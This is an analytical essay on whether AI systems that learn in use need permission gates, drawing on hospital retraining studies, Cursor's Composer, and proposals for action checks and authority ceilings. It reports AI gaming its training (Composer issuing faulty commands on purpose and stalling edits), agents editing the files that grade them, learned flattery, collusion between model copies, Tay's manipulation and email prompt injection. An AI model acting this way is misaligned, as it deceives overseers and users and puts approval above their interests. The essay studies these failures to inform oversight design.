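The best-known example of planted lessons is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft said that it had built filters and tested the bot with varied groups of users, but had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group exploited. Tay used what it learned from these users without anyone approving it, and anyone who had checked the lessons would have rejected them. However, some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. That involves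 no learning, so only an action check on its posts could have stopped them. Microsoft never published enough about how Tay worked for anyone to tell how many of the abusive posts came from learning rather than repetition.

A shared memory could spread a bad lesson without any attacker. Han and colleagues put eight copies of a model in a game where each decided whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. Every copy saw the others' choices and results. The researchers had trained some groups against colluding, which lowered the rate at first. Collusion then climbed over the three rounds where two or four colluders were enough to succeed. Where six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding. The shared record was accurate, since collusion had been profitable,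 so a gate that checked memories for accuracy would have let the lesson through.

The game had only three rounds, and its rules rewarded misconduct. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a broader fear that an agent with conflicting goals, such as being helpful and being harmless, might resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other and save its conclusion where every copy can read it. Nobody has shown this happening in a deployed system.

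### How far the evidence reaches

A sceptic can object that most of this evidence comes from one-off fine-tuning or small agents in invented settings. Sorting the experiments by what changed in each one shows where this objection is strong.

| Experiment | What changed | How often it learned | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Weights | Once | 100 harmless examples |
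| Betley and colleagues | Weights | Once | Insecure code |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Weights | Repeatedly, up to 200 steps in the tracked runs | Problems the model set itself |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Stored memory | Repeatedly, 100 rounds | Simulated customers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stored memory | Repeatedly, over 800 steps in the longest runs | Harmless tasks |
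| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory procedures or tools | Repeatedly, five tasks | Harmless tasks found by a search |
| Mao and colleagues | Skills | Repeatedly, six updates | Malicious and harmless tasks |
| Han and colleagues, collusion | Shared record | Repeatedly, three rounds | A game that could reward collusion |

The sceptic is mostly right about changes to the weights. The most dramatic results come from single training runs, and the self-training experiments used models far behind the frontier that had no real users. None of the experiments updated a leading model from the public's everyday reactions and tracked its safety. GPT-4o is the closest case, but we can't estimate how common bad releases are from one example. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that gradual learning only adds opportunities for the failures seen in one-off training. They may be right, but a developer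 that retrains daily could also include some safety training every day, and nobody has tested how the two effects compare.

The objection is much weaker for stored memory. Zhao and colleagues tested repeated learning on commercial models with fixed weights, as in products, and safety fell in every model. Das and colleagues included the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed 30% of the tests found by search, against 61% for Kimi K2.5. Better models may be less affected by bad lessons, though the search fitted the tests to each model. The settings are still artificial, and the tests lasted only a few hundred steps, while a company might run an agent for years.

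To use these percentages, an operator also needs to account for how often the relevant requests occur. Most of the percentages describe how a system responds to harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A rise in compliance from 37% to 50% then adds 13 harmful answers per million requests. That would be intolerable if the requests concerned weapons and minor if they concerned rude jokes. By contrast, a refund agent that has learned to pay everyone makes its mistake on ordinary requests, so its losses grow with the total number of requests it handles.

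*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate of harm per update. Among agents that revised their own saved instructions, 12.4% of updates were harmful, mostly because they made performance worse. With safeguards, 6.2% were harmful, but the safeguards also blocked 16.5% of improvements. If updates went wrong independently, an agent that made ten would have a 73% chance of at least one harmful update without safeguards and a 47% chance with them. In fact, the failures clustered in a few agents' histories, and average performance could improve despite them, so an operator who watched only the average might miss them.

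## Estimating what a permission requirement costs

A permission requirement delays good updates as well as bad ones. While an update waits for review, the system keeps making the mistakes the update would correct, and its training data becomes more out of date. Review also costs money, and a competitor that skips it can release improvements sooner. Few people have measured these effects for language models, but there is good evidence from hospitals on one of them, the loss of accuracy when a model is not updated.

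### How frozen models decay

Hospitals have used statistical models for years to predict outcomes such as admissions and deaths, and they later learn whether each prediction came true. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, and engineers retrain them deliberately. Researchers can use old records to test how a model would have performed if engineers had retrained it more or less often.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission from what the hospital knows at triage. Adding up the chances gives a forecast of the beds needed, so three children with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day. Without retraining,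 the forecast missed the true daily number by an average of 2.73 beds in 2019 and 10.6 in the first half of 2024. With weekly retraining, the average error fell from 2.47 beds to 1.78 over the same period.

| Time between retrainings | Average daily error over five years (beds) |
|---|---|
| One week | 2.57 |
| Two weeks | 2.61 |
| One month | 2.73 |
| Two months | 2.88 |
| Three months | 3.69 |
| Six months | 3.53 |
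| One year | 4.08 |
| Two years | 3.94 |
| Three years | 5.86 |
| Never retrained | 7.69 |

The difference in error between weekly and monthly retraining was small enough to be due to chance. The error was significantly larger when retraining happened every two months or less often, although at two months the difference was only about 0.3 beds.

A four-week review would add to the age of such a hospital's model, on top of the time between retrainings. If the hospital retrains monthly and reviews each version for four weeks, a version is four weeks old when it goes into use and about eight weeks old when the next one replaces it, or six weeks on average. Retraining every three months without a review gives nearly the same average age, and that schedule had an error of 3.69 beds. If the hospital instead retrained every week and kept four reviews going at once, the average age would be four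 and a half weeks, about the same as retraining every two months without a review. These comparisons are rough because Williams and colleagues didn't test review delays. Retraining took about five minutes on their hardware, so review would account for nearly all of the wait for a new version.

Delay does the most harm when the world changes suddenly. Most of the frozen model's decline in Perth came after January 2022, when Covid-19 cases rose sharply in Western Australia. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor compares incoming patients with those in the training data, so it can raise an alarm before anyone knows who died. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, and updating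 the model in response to such alarms significantly improved its predictions. A four-week review starting at the beginning of April would have kept the old model in use for nearly all of the month. Sometimes a system that can't be updated quickly has to be shut down. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alarm that had to be taken out of service during the pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the change in patients.

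Freezing a model does little harm when conditions barely change. Resistance rates were fairly stable in the data behind *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, and a year later the original model did about as well as a retrained one and an incrementally updated one. Occasional updates can also be enough. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, half-yearly retraining raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%, and quarterly retraining gave 85.7%. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model of kidney injury that stayed well calibrated for six years with one retraining and two smaller adjustments, each prompted by monitoring. A frozen model is better for some purposes. *Continual updating and monitoring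 of clinical prediction models* gives the example of audits that compare hospitals, which need the same standard throughout.

Updating a model can do damage, but when it helps, infrequent updates can keep most of the benefit. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) examines a model that predicts whether a patient will survive the first year after a lung transplant. The score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Without updates, the model scored 0.118. Adjusting only the overall level of its predictions every quarter lowered the score to 0.113, and doing so every two years lowered it to 0.114.

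Refitting the whole model every quarter on new patients alone left the score at 0.118 and made the model worse at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive. Each refit had to estimate 15 numbers from only about 60 deaths. Adding the previous seven quarters of data fixed most of this. Schnellinger and colleagues also tried a statistical procedure that decided each quarter whether to update the model, and how. It made 12 of a possible 24 updates, and the resulting model still ranked patients less well than the model that was never updated. The simulation used each group's one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter's patients, but a real hospital would have had to wait a year for those outcomes, and a four-week review would have added little to that delay.

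### Cursor's gains from rapid learning

For language models, the main evidence that frequent learning helps comes from Cursor, which sells the models. Besides the gains in accepted suggestions and lasting edits, Jackson and colleagues report that Composer responded 10.3% faster. All these figures compare a new version with an old one. Cursor published no comparison between frequent and infrequent updates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain would remain if updates were delayed.

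There is a technical reason to expect that some of it wouldn't. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which tries out different actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. If *s* is the state of a user's code, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the reward and *θ* stands for the weights, the method changes the weights in the direction

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *θ*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)],

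where *J* is the average reward and π is the model's probability of taking each action. The average E covers actions that the current model takes. As soon as the weights change, the existing data describe the previous model, so, as Jackson and colleagues explain, Cursor has to release the new version to find out how it behaves. A hundred such steps at two hours each take a little over eight days. With a four-week review between steps, they would take nearly eight years.

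Cursor could reduce this loss by running unreviewed versions on a group of volunteers and seeking permission only for general release, although the volunteers would then bear the risk. It might also get some of the benefit by filtering suggestions with a separate model. Jackson and colleagues mention that GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a small model in 2022 to score each suggestion and hide those below 15%. They call this viable but say they wanted something more general. A reviewer who is told that a product needs live learning should ask how well a filter like this would work instead.

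Cursor's engineers train Composer on live use because they can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer, whose reactions a simulation would get wrong. But real use also gave Composer new ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued a faulty command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue faulty commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply, but the engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

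Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to get work done will object, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. That is true of a model that stops editing code, but less true of GPT-4o's flattery, which users rewarded. Stopping live learning wouldn't remove the problem, since Cursor also found unexpected cheating when it trained Composer 2.5 on large numbers of artificial tasks.

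### The case for autonomous learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make a much broader case for learning in use. They consider autonomous learning essential to a reliable system. They argue that collecting more data before release isn't enough, because the real world keeps changing and producing cases that no training set contains. Developers can fine-tune a model for a particular use, but this takes a lot of expert work and may fail because the model was not designed to adapt. Animals learn from whatever is around them, whereas current AI systems depend on human experts to choose the data, the training methods and the order in which to apply them.

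Their proposed design would automate that work. System A learns by observing, as infants do when they pick up the sounds of their native language. System B learns by acting, as infants do when they learn to walk. System M controls both by selecting what to learn from, setting how strongly each experience counts, and switching between observing, acting and rehearsing from memory. Developers would run huge numbers of simulated lifetimes and adjust the starting state of all three systems according to how well each lifetime went. Within a lifetime, A and B would keep learning while M stayed the same.

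Requiring a person to approve every update would bring back the experts the design is supposed to replace. The paper's argument is a good reason to want systems that adapt, but it doesn't settle who should approve the adaptation. The Perth model adapted well with scheduled retraining, but it had one narrow task and a clear measure of success. A home robot has neither, and when it meets a new kind of door, it can't wait four weeks to learn how to open it.

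Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that greater freedom to explore makes it harder to guarantee that a system keeps to its intended objectives. They also warn that a system guided by internal signals such as curiosity could go wrong much as animals become addicted. Their suggested remedies include auditing and the ability to intervene in System M or constrain it. Since M doesn't change during a lifetime, a reviewer could approve it once, with limits on what it may do, instead of approving each thing that A and B learn. The reviewer still wouldn't know in advance what the system will learn, because the same M could lead to very different behaviour in different surroundings. However, Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away. A regulator who restricts learning now gives up gains like Cursor's, and at most delays the research that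 might produce such learners.

### Corrections that have to wait

Delay could also make a system less safe. Developers discover some misbehaviour only after release, and a system that can learn from use could quickly learn to stop it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that retraining could be a more robust remedy than adding an instruction to the prompt, which is the usual fix. It also describes a hypothetical developer who gives a learning model a little training in good character every day before returning it to users. Under a four-week review, each day's correction would arrive four weeks late, and in the meantime the system would either keep learning from users or have to stop.

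The post cautions that methods good at teaching new skills may not be equally good at teaching good behaviour. The experiments in the previous section give some reason for this doubt, since safety training repaired one model easily and another hardly at all. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports a narrower conclusion, that operators should be able to withdraw an update at once. Restoring a version that reviewers have already approved shouldn't require a second approval. A new correction is harder to exempt, because a developer in a hurry can describe almost any update as a fix. The operator could allow urgent corrections after a short test, limit them to the fault in question, and complete the review afterwards.

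### Personalisation, review expense and competition

Personalised learning multiplies the number of reviews. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations, whose code often follows distinctive patterns. If it made one for each of 1,000 customers and updated each version monthly, it would have 12,000 updates a year to review. If it reviewed only the shared model, customers would have no assurance about the versions they use. If it gave up personalisation, customers' programmers would have to keep correcting the same habits in the model's code. No one has published a good estimate of the value lost this way. Reviewing what a system has learned about one person also means looking at that person's information, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individualised models could raise real privacy concerns.

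*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a thorough review at a bank that uses a model to raise customers' credit limits. Analysts write a document on data quality, how scores become decisions, and tests for discrimination. An independent risk unit checks it with help from credit and regulatory experts, and internal auditors later verify that everyone followed the procedure. Another organisation runs each new lending model on 100 existing client files. Its relationship managers compare the results with their own judgement, and the team that built the model investigates any disagreements.

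Much of this work takes the same effort however many customers the model serves, which favours large firms. A hypothetical €50,000 review would cost a company with 10 million customers half a cent per customer, and one with 10,000 customers €5 per customer. If each monthly update needed a review, the smaller company would pay €60 per customer each year. Lanzolla and colleagues give no costs, so the real difference could be smaller, particularly if small firms shared reviewers or bought models that had already been reviewed. The banks evidently think the work is worthwhile for lending decisions, but it would be hard to justify for a tool that completes lines of code.

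A firm that reviews its updates also has to compete with firms that don't. GitHub said it had released several major updates to its own edit-prediction model since launching it in February of the same year, so a rival that spent a month on each review could fall behind. This is evidence that the market moves fast, not that GitHub skips review. The pressure will probably grow if learning in use becomes a large advantage. A legal requirement that covers every firm in a market removes much of this disadvantage, but it has less effect on software that users run on their own machines or obtain from abroad. A strict rule could therefore move some learning to places where nobody reviews it.

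### A break-even calculation

An operator can count errors to compare the harm caused by delay with the harm a permission requirement prevents. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a good update prevents 50 errors a week and that review takes four weeks. Suppose also that 2% of updates are bad, and that each bad one causes 20,000 errors before the operator withdraws it.

Delay then causes an average of 0.98 × 50 × 4 = 196 errors per update. Without a gate, bad updates cause an average of 0.02 × 20,000 = 400 errors per update. A gate that catches 80% of bad updates prevents 320 of these errors, so after counting the errors from delay, it reduces the total by 124 per update. A gate that catches 40% prevents only 160, so it increases the total by 36.

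For the general case, let *b* be the number of errors a good update prevents each week, *T* the length of the review in weeks, *q* the share of updates that are bad, and *H* the number of errors a bad update causes. The gate breaks even when its catch rate is

*c* = (1 − *q*)*bT* / (*qH*) = 196 / 400 = 49%.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the catch rate. An operator has to measure that rate separately, because a record of approvals and refusals doesn't show how many bad updates were approved.

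Quick rollback weakens the case for a gate. Suppose the 20,000 errors build up evenly over four weeks, and better monitoring lets the operator withdraw a bad update after one week. The update then causes 5,000 errors. Even a gate that caught every bad update would prevent an average of 100 errors per update, fewer than the 196 added by a four-week delay. A shorter review strengthens the case for a gate, as this table of break-even catch rates shows.

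| Length of review | Bad update causes 20,000 errors | Rollback after one week limits it to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 49% | Never breaks even |
| One week | 12% | 49% |
| One day | 2% | 7% |

A shorter review will probably miss more. But with 20,000 errors at stake, a one-week review that catches more than about 43% does better than a four-week review that catches 80%. An operator can also save time by agreeing on a change plan in advance, so that reviewers already know what to test.

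The right-hand column applies only if someone notices the fault quickly and can still undo its effects. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, even though the fault was conspicuous. A lending model could become slightly unfair to one group without anyone noticing for months.

The calculation also leaves out the expense of review and the good updates that the gate wrongly refuses. Refusals can matter more than delay. If a good update would have stayed useful for 26 weeks after the review, refusing it allows 1,300 errors that it would have prevented. A gate that refuses 5% of good updates adds another 64 errors per update on average, which raises the break-even catch rate for a four-week review from 49% to 65%. The safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* blocked 16.5% of improvements. At that rate, the gate in this example would cause more errors than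 it prevented, even if it caught every bad update.

The example also assumes that developers can prepare the next update while the last one is under review. Cursor's method doesn't allow this because each step needs data from the version before it. A long review would therefore reduce the number of updates as well as delay them.

Finally, the calculation treats every error as equally serious. If a good update prevents misspelt names and a bad one causes wrong drug doses, the operator should give the wrong doses more weight. Counting each wrong dose as ten misspelt names lowers the break-even catch rate for a four-week review from 49% to about 5%.

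## Choosing whether to restrict learning, actions or both

The break-even calculation compares a gate on learning with no gate. An operator can also leave learning unrestricted and limit what the system may do. Error counts alone can't settle which control to use, because people on both sides of the dispute also argue from principle.

### The case for permission by default

Supporters of a gate can argue that accountability requires an identifiable decision. When a frozen version of CodeBot causes harm, an investigator can find out who released it and which test results they had seen. But if CodeBot picks up a bad habit from six months of corrections, nobody decided that it should. The programmers were correcting code, and the developer had only built a way for CodeBot to learn from them.

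This argument is stronger when the injured person wants an explanation than when they want compensation. A company that releases a learning system has also made a decision, and a court could hold it liable for what the system becomes, much as a dog's owner can be liable when the dog bites someone. But the injured person may also want to know why anyone thought the change was acceptable, and a log of changes doesn't contain the answer unless somebody considered the question. That person could have considered a whole class of changes in advance, so the argument supports requiring someone to decide which changes are acceptable, without requiring them to review every update.

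Supporters can also point out that some changes are impossible to undo. Usually a rollback fails to reverse something the system did, such as making a payment or deleting a file, and checking those actions would protect against that more directly than a gate. Irreversibility counts in favour of a gate when the lesson itself spreads. If a fleet of robots shares a lesson overnight and other companies' robots copy it, nobody may be able to find every copy. People also change in response to a system. If a patient has spent a year hearing what she wants to hear, restoring the old version won't repair her judgement.

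*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) starts from what the user agreed to. A user gives a coding agent access to a repository when the agent has a particular memory and set of tools. Suppose the agent then saves a rule from an untrusted tool's output and replaces its local testing routine with one that uses the network. The changed agent keeps the access, although the user evaluated only the earlier version.

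Most people evaluate very little before they accept a service, and many who buy a personal assistant expect it to learn, so they have accepted a range of behaviour more than a particular version. Zhang and Zhang warn that repeated confirmation causes "consent fatigue", so instead of asking people again after every change, they would list in the original permission the kinds of change that don't invalidate it. If the agent changes in some other way, an external monitor suspends the permission before the next action that needs it. Even this covers only the person who gave permission, so when a bank approves an update to its lending model, the borrowers haven't agreed to anything.

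### The case against

Opponents can reply that learning is part of ordinary use. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), an essay about robots, argues that an operator deploys a learning robot precisely because it will change. It cites ASPIRE, an NVIDIA system that writes robot skills and keeps those that pass testing. ASPIRE's success rate on long tasks it had not seen before rose from 4% to 31% with no person involved. A warehouse robot would hardly be worth having if it needed approval to remember where the tape is, and employers don't make new employees ask permission before learning the job.

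The comparison with employees is enough to reject a rule requiring permission for all learning, but not one limited to lessons with wide or serious effects. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) explains that organisations can give people discretion because supervision, professional duties and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation restrain how they use it. The prospect of losing a career does not restrain software. An employee's bad lesson also tends to stay with one person for a while, whereas an agent's can reach every copy at once.

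Refusing an update can also harm people. Suppose a hospital's system learns to recognise an infection that its tested version misses. If reviewers spend a month on the update, or wrongly refuse it, some patients will go untreated, and nobody may ever know which ones. The hospital can't defend this by arguing that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, because it is still using the old version on patients every day. A better reason for delay is that staff know the old version's mistakes and can work around them, while nobody knows the new version's mistakes yet. That justifies a delay only while reviewers are learning something that could change their decision.

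The most far-reaching objection to requiring permission to learn is that knowledge does no harm until an agent acts on it. An agent that has learned how to empty a bank account harms nobody until it moves the money. If software outside the agent reliably blocks the transfer, it may not matter what the agent has learned or whether anyone approved it. This argument holds for bank transfers, which software can recognise and block, but it is weaker for advice, where the harm depends on whether what the agent says is right.

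### Free learning under fixed authority

The main alternative to a permission requirement, which builds on that last objection, is to let a system learn freely but set fixed limits on what it may do. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by the group that wrote the robot essay, describes a way to do this.

Suppose a bank applied their method to CodeBot. The bank would first write down what CodeBot is for, what it must never do, and the most authority it can have. It might let CodeBot read the repository and edit source code, but not edit the tests that check its work, read passwords, or alter logs and permissions. This document, the frozen commitment, leaves out CodeBot's weights, memories and skills, so they can change without affecting it.

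Software then computes a digest of the commitment, a short string produced by a hash function. Finding a different document with the same digest is practically impossible. The system recomputes the digest each time it starts, so an auditor can confirm that the commitment is still the one the bank approved. A digest of the weights would not work for this, because it would change at the first update. But an auditor can't tell from a matching digest how CodeBot has changed within the limits the commitment sets.

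While CodeBot runs, an action check judges each action CodeBot proposes by what the action does. An edit to a test file counts as tampering with a test, whatever CodeBot calls it. The check must also consider the effects of combined actions. CodeBot might be allowed to read customer records and to send messages, but not to send customer records in messages. The check must therefore treat the flow of data from records to messages as a separate effect.

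CodeBot can give up authority on its own but needs the bank's signature to gain any. To let it edit tests, the bank must use its cryptographic key to sign a change to the commitment. The signature covers the old and new commitments, the reason and the time, and the change produces a new digest. The bank must sign even if CodeBot gives up several powers in exchange for a new one. According to *Governable Individuals*, learning that stays within the commitment goes into a signed log and needs no approval.

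In practice, learning and authority are harder to separate. Qin and colleagues describe a robot that harmlessly learns to grip lower because a glass shelf flexes. But if it generalises this into a rule to override its grip limits when uncertain, it has saved a memory that would take it beyond its authority. An action check can block the stronger grip if it measures force. Qin and colleagues would also require a signature when a supplier replaces the underlying model, but not when the robot's own experience alters the weights. Yet a year of learning could change a robot's behaviour as much as a new model would, so it's hard to see why only the new model should need approval.

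### What the conservation theorem proves

The technical paper's first theorem concerns the chance that an agent ever exceeds its authority. Let *π* be an action or program that the agent proposes in a situation *σ*, let *τ* be what happens when it runs, and let eff(*τ*) be the true effect. The checker can't see the true effect in advance, so it computes an estimate *A*(*π*, *σ*), which should include every effect that could occur. Write *x* ⊑ *y* for "*x* uses no more authority than *y*", and let *ℓ* be the ceiling in the commitment. The action check allows *π* only if

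*A*(*π*, *σ*) ⊑ *ℓ*.

In the paper's main example, authority is a list of yes-or-no items such as changing a test or reading a secret. An action stays under the ceiling if it uses no item that the operator hasn't granted. The theorem states that over a run of *n* checks,

Pr[eff(*τ*(*t*)) ⋢ *ℓ* for some *t* ≤ *n*] ≤ *δ*(checker, *n*) + *δ*(implementation) + *δ*(hash).

The chance that the agent ever exceeds its authority is at most the sum of the chances of three failures: the checker underestimates an effect at some point in the run, a software fault lets an action bypass the check, or someone swaps the commitment for another with the same digest.

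If the checker's estimate is sound, then eff(*τ*) ⊑ *A*(*π*, *σ*). The check has allowed the action, so *A*(*π*, *σ*) ⊑ *ℓ*, and therefore eff(*τ*) ⊑ *ℓ*. Only the three failures can invalidate this proof. Learning affects which actions the agent proposes, but not the ceiling or the checker, so the bound holds however wrong the agent's lessons are.

This works only if every action passes through the check and the learned parts of the system can't alter the commitment, the ceiling, the stored signatures or the checker's code. An agent that administers the server its checker runs on would probably violate this condition. The theorem also assumes a checker that rarely underestimates an effect. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of building one for an open-ended set of actions, such as arbitrary commands and generated programs. They call the problem undecidable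 in general, which means that no program can settle every case correctly. An operator can always make a checker safer by having it refuse whatever it can't analyse, but this would make a coding agent much less useful.

Small error rates also add up. If each check independently has a one-in-a-million chance of letting a forbidden effect through, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding its authority on the first day and a 31% chance within a year.

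Qin and colleagues argue that their method keeps the open problem from growing with the agent's competence, because the checker is fixed. That holds only if *δ*(checker, *n*) covers the worst actions any agent could propose. An error rate measured on today's agent doesn't cover them, because an agent that keeps learning may more often propose actions that the checker misjudges, even without trying to.

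Their experiments used small open models. Without the action check, agents under pressure to pass a test sometimes tried to edit the files that graded them. This happened rarely or never on some tasks, and in every run on the hardest. With the check, no forbidden effect occurred, which the design guarantees as long as the checker classifies each action correctly. When the group attacked its own checker, simpler versions let many forbidden effects through and the strongest let none through. The attacks were few and targeted a structured file system, which is much easier to check than everything a computer can do. The experiments didn't follow an agent through months of learning, so the claim that authority stays fixed during learning depends on the proof.

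The group also tested whether an agent could learn restraint from having its proposed actions refused. Agents that drew a general rule from past refusals proposed fewer forbidden actions in new situations. But they did at least as well when the researchers had shuffled the reasons for the refusals, so they had apparently become cautious about certain kinds of action without understanding the operator's rule. An operator therefore shouldn't replace the check with learned restraint. The group has built a similar system itself and asks readers to take that into account when weighing its examples.

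### Changing authority when the system changes

A fixed ceiling gives a system the same authority after it learns as before. Zhang and Zhang also fix a ceiling, but let the authority in use vary beneath it. The software proposes some authority at a given moment, and the agent gets only the part that lies within the ceiling. The agent can always move to less authority, but needs evidence to move to more. If it can produce that evidence itself, such as by running its own tests, the ceiling is the only real protection against a hostile agent. A tighter limit requires evidence from outside the agent.

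Shajari's proposal goes further by reassessing a system's authority after each relevant learning event. Under this proposal, a test result is valid if it's authentic and still in date, and applicable if it describes the current system. Suppose a trading agent updates its memory and learns a new way to execute orders. The old test of its order execution is still valid but no longer applicable, so it can't justify live trading by the new version. The agent might keep its authority to analyse shares and run simulations, while a person approves each live order until an independent evaluator has tested the new version. If the tests go well, the agent can regain authority up to the ceiling its owner set.

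This rule is attractive because a system can go on learning while it waits for approval to act. For a fast learner, however, it may amount to requiring permission to learn. If a trading agent changes every night and an evaluation takes a week, the strictest version of the rule would never let it trade alone. Shajari also offers looser versions, in which the agent keeps whatever authority its old evidence still supports, or evaluators test in advance for a whole class of changes.

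Somebody must still recognise which learning events are relevant. Shajari uses a map of dependencies that records which evidence supports which authority, and notes that a change nobody observes leaves the old authority in force. Side effects make relevant changes hard to recognise. After GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, it gave hostile answers on other subjects, which a map linking training on code only to authority over code would have missed. Shajari tested the prototype with a simulated broker on the replacement of one model by another, changes in market conditions and the rejection of outdated orders, but not on online learning. Shajari also designed the test scenarios along with the system, so the results show that the software follows its rules, but not how often those rules would prevent harm.

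*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from the robotics company Wybe Labs, uses a much simpler rule. The more freely a robot learns, the less autonomy it may have, on a scale from 0 to 5. A robot that doesn't learn, or whose updates pass a gate, may reach level 4. One that learns on site may reach level 3. One that learns from a whole fleet may reach only level 2, where people supervise its tasks, unless each site gates the updates. An operator can apply this rule without understanding what the robot has learned, but the cap is the same whether the robot has learned the layout of a corridor or a new way to lift patients.

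The preprint also shows how learning complicates earned authority. In its care-home example, a robot reaches level 3 after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than one intervention. If the robot learns during those hours, some of the evidence is about earlier versions of it. Eide and Holt present their thresholds as unvalidated proposals.

### Limiting what a system may learn

All of these schemes control learning through what the system may do. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, restricts the learning itself. In Ferreira's account, which is purely theoretical, people who delegate a task are exposed to what the system may become as well as to what it does. If *S* is the system's state, *θ* its learned parameters and *U* the set of admissible updates, every update must satisfy

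(*S*(*t* + 1), *θ*(*t* + 1)) ∈ *U*(*t*).

The set of permitted updates depends on the system's current state and parameters, its mandate from the person it serves, and what happened after its last action. Learning can make any update within the set but can't enlarge it. The system's authority and hard constraints can change only with explicit approval, not through ordinary learning. *Governed Individuation* would let CodeBot learn that passwords are useful, because the action check would stop it from reading them. Ferreira's theory would let an operator block the lesson as well as the action.

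The definition doesn't include a way to tell whether an update belongs to the set. Software could check a stored note for forbidden instructions, but after a change to the weights, somebody would have to test how the new version behaves, which is what a gate does. So an operator who adopted the theory would still need a gate, though much of it could run automatically if the set were approved in advance.

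### A medical adviser that learns to flatter

Even a perfect action check can't stop a system from learning to do a permitted action badly. Suppose a health app's adviser may answer questions, send reminders and recommend seeing a doctor, but can't prescribe drugs or share records. It learns from patients' ratings. A man writes that his chest hurts when he climbs stairs. The tested version would have told him to get medical help that day. The new version tells him that it's probably stress, and he gives it five stars. The action check allows both answers because the adviser is permitted to answer questions.

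In both cases, the action check detects only that the adviser sends text to its patient. It therefore computes the same *A*(*π*, *σ*) and has to allow both replies or refuse both. The conservation theorem still holds, because the adviser never exceeds its authority. Zhang and Zhang note that their own theorem doesn't show that a permitted action serves the user's intent.

Ferreira's theory includes a measure of this kind of harm, which it calls agency loss. Let *b*\* be what the system did, let *b*′ be the best thing it could have done within its authority, and let *V* be the value of each to the person it serves, judged by their mandate and the best available information. The loss is

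*L* = *V*(*b*′) − *V*(*b*\*).

Suppose urgent advice to the man is worth 10 and false reassurance is worth 2, so each false reassurance loses 8. If learning leads the adviser to falsely reassure 30% of such patients instead of 5%, the average loss rises from 0.4 to 2.4, even though the adviser still takes no forbidden actions.

To calculate this, an evaluator needs to know more about the patient's condition than the adviser does. Researchers can supply the right answer in a trial, but once the system is in use, Ferreira would rely on the record and on corrections from the user. A flattered patient has little reason to correct anything. Ferreira also warns that unrestricted adaptation could lead a system to manipulate a user's emotions. The adviser is invented, but OpenAI's withdrawn update and the agent that recommended deep breathing for a gunshot wound are real examples of systems that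 put approval ahead of the user's interests.

A provider could add a second model that reviews the medical content of each reply. This would catch some bad advice, but the second model would need medical knowledge, and it would not be the simple, fixed checker the theorem depends on. It could also miss a gradual shift. Most people with mild symptoms should hear that they're probably fine, so many of the adviser's reassuring replies would look reasonable one at a time. A gate can instead compare whole versions of the adviser. If reviewers gave the old and new versions the same 200 cases in which the right answer is unwelcome, they would expect about 10 false reassurances from the old version and 60 from the new one.

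### Harm that a gate on learning can't stop

A gate on learning can't stop harm that a system causes without learning. For example, a frozen agent that reads email can follow a malicious instruction hidden in a message. Frozen models also break rules without being tricked. Eide and Holt cite Google DeepMind tests of leading models from 2025, each of which violated at least 30% of its safety constraints when it had to reason about a robot's body, physics and images together. Checking actions could stop some of these violations, whatever caused them.

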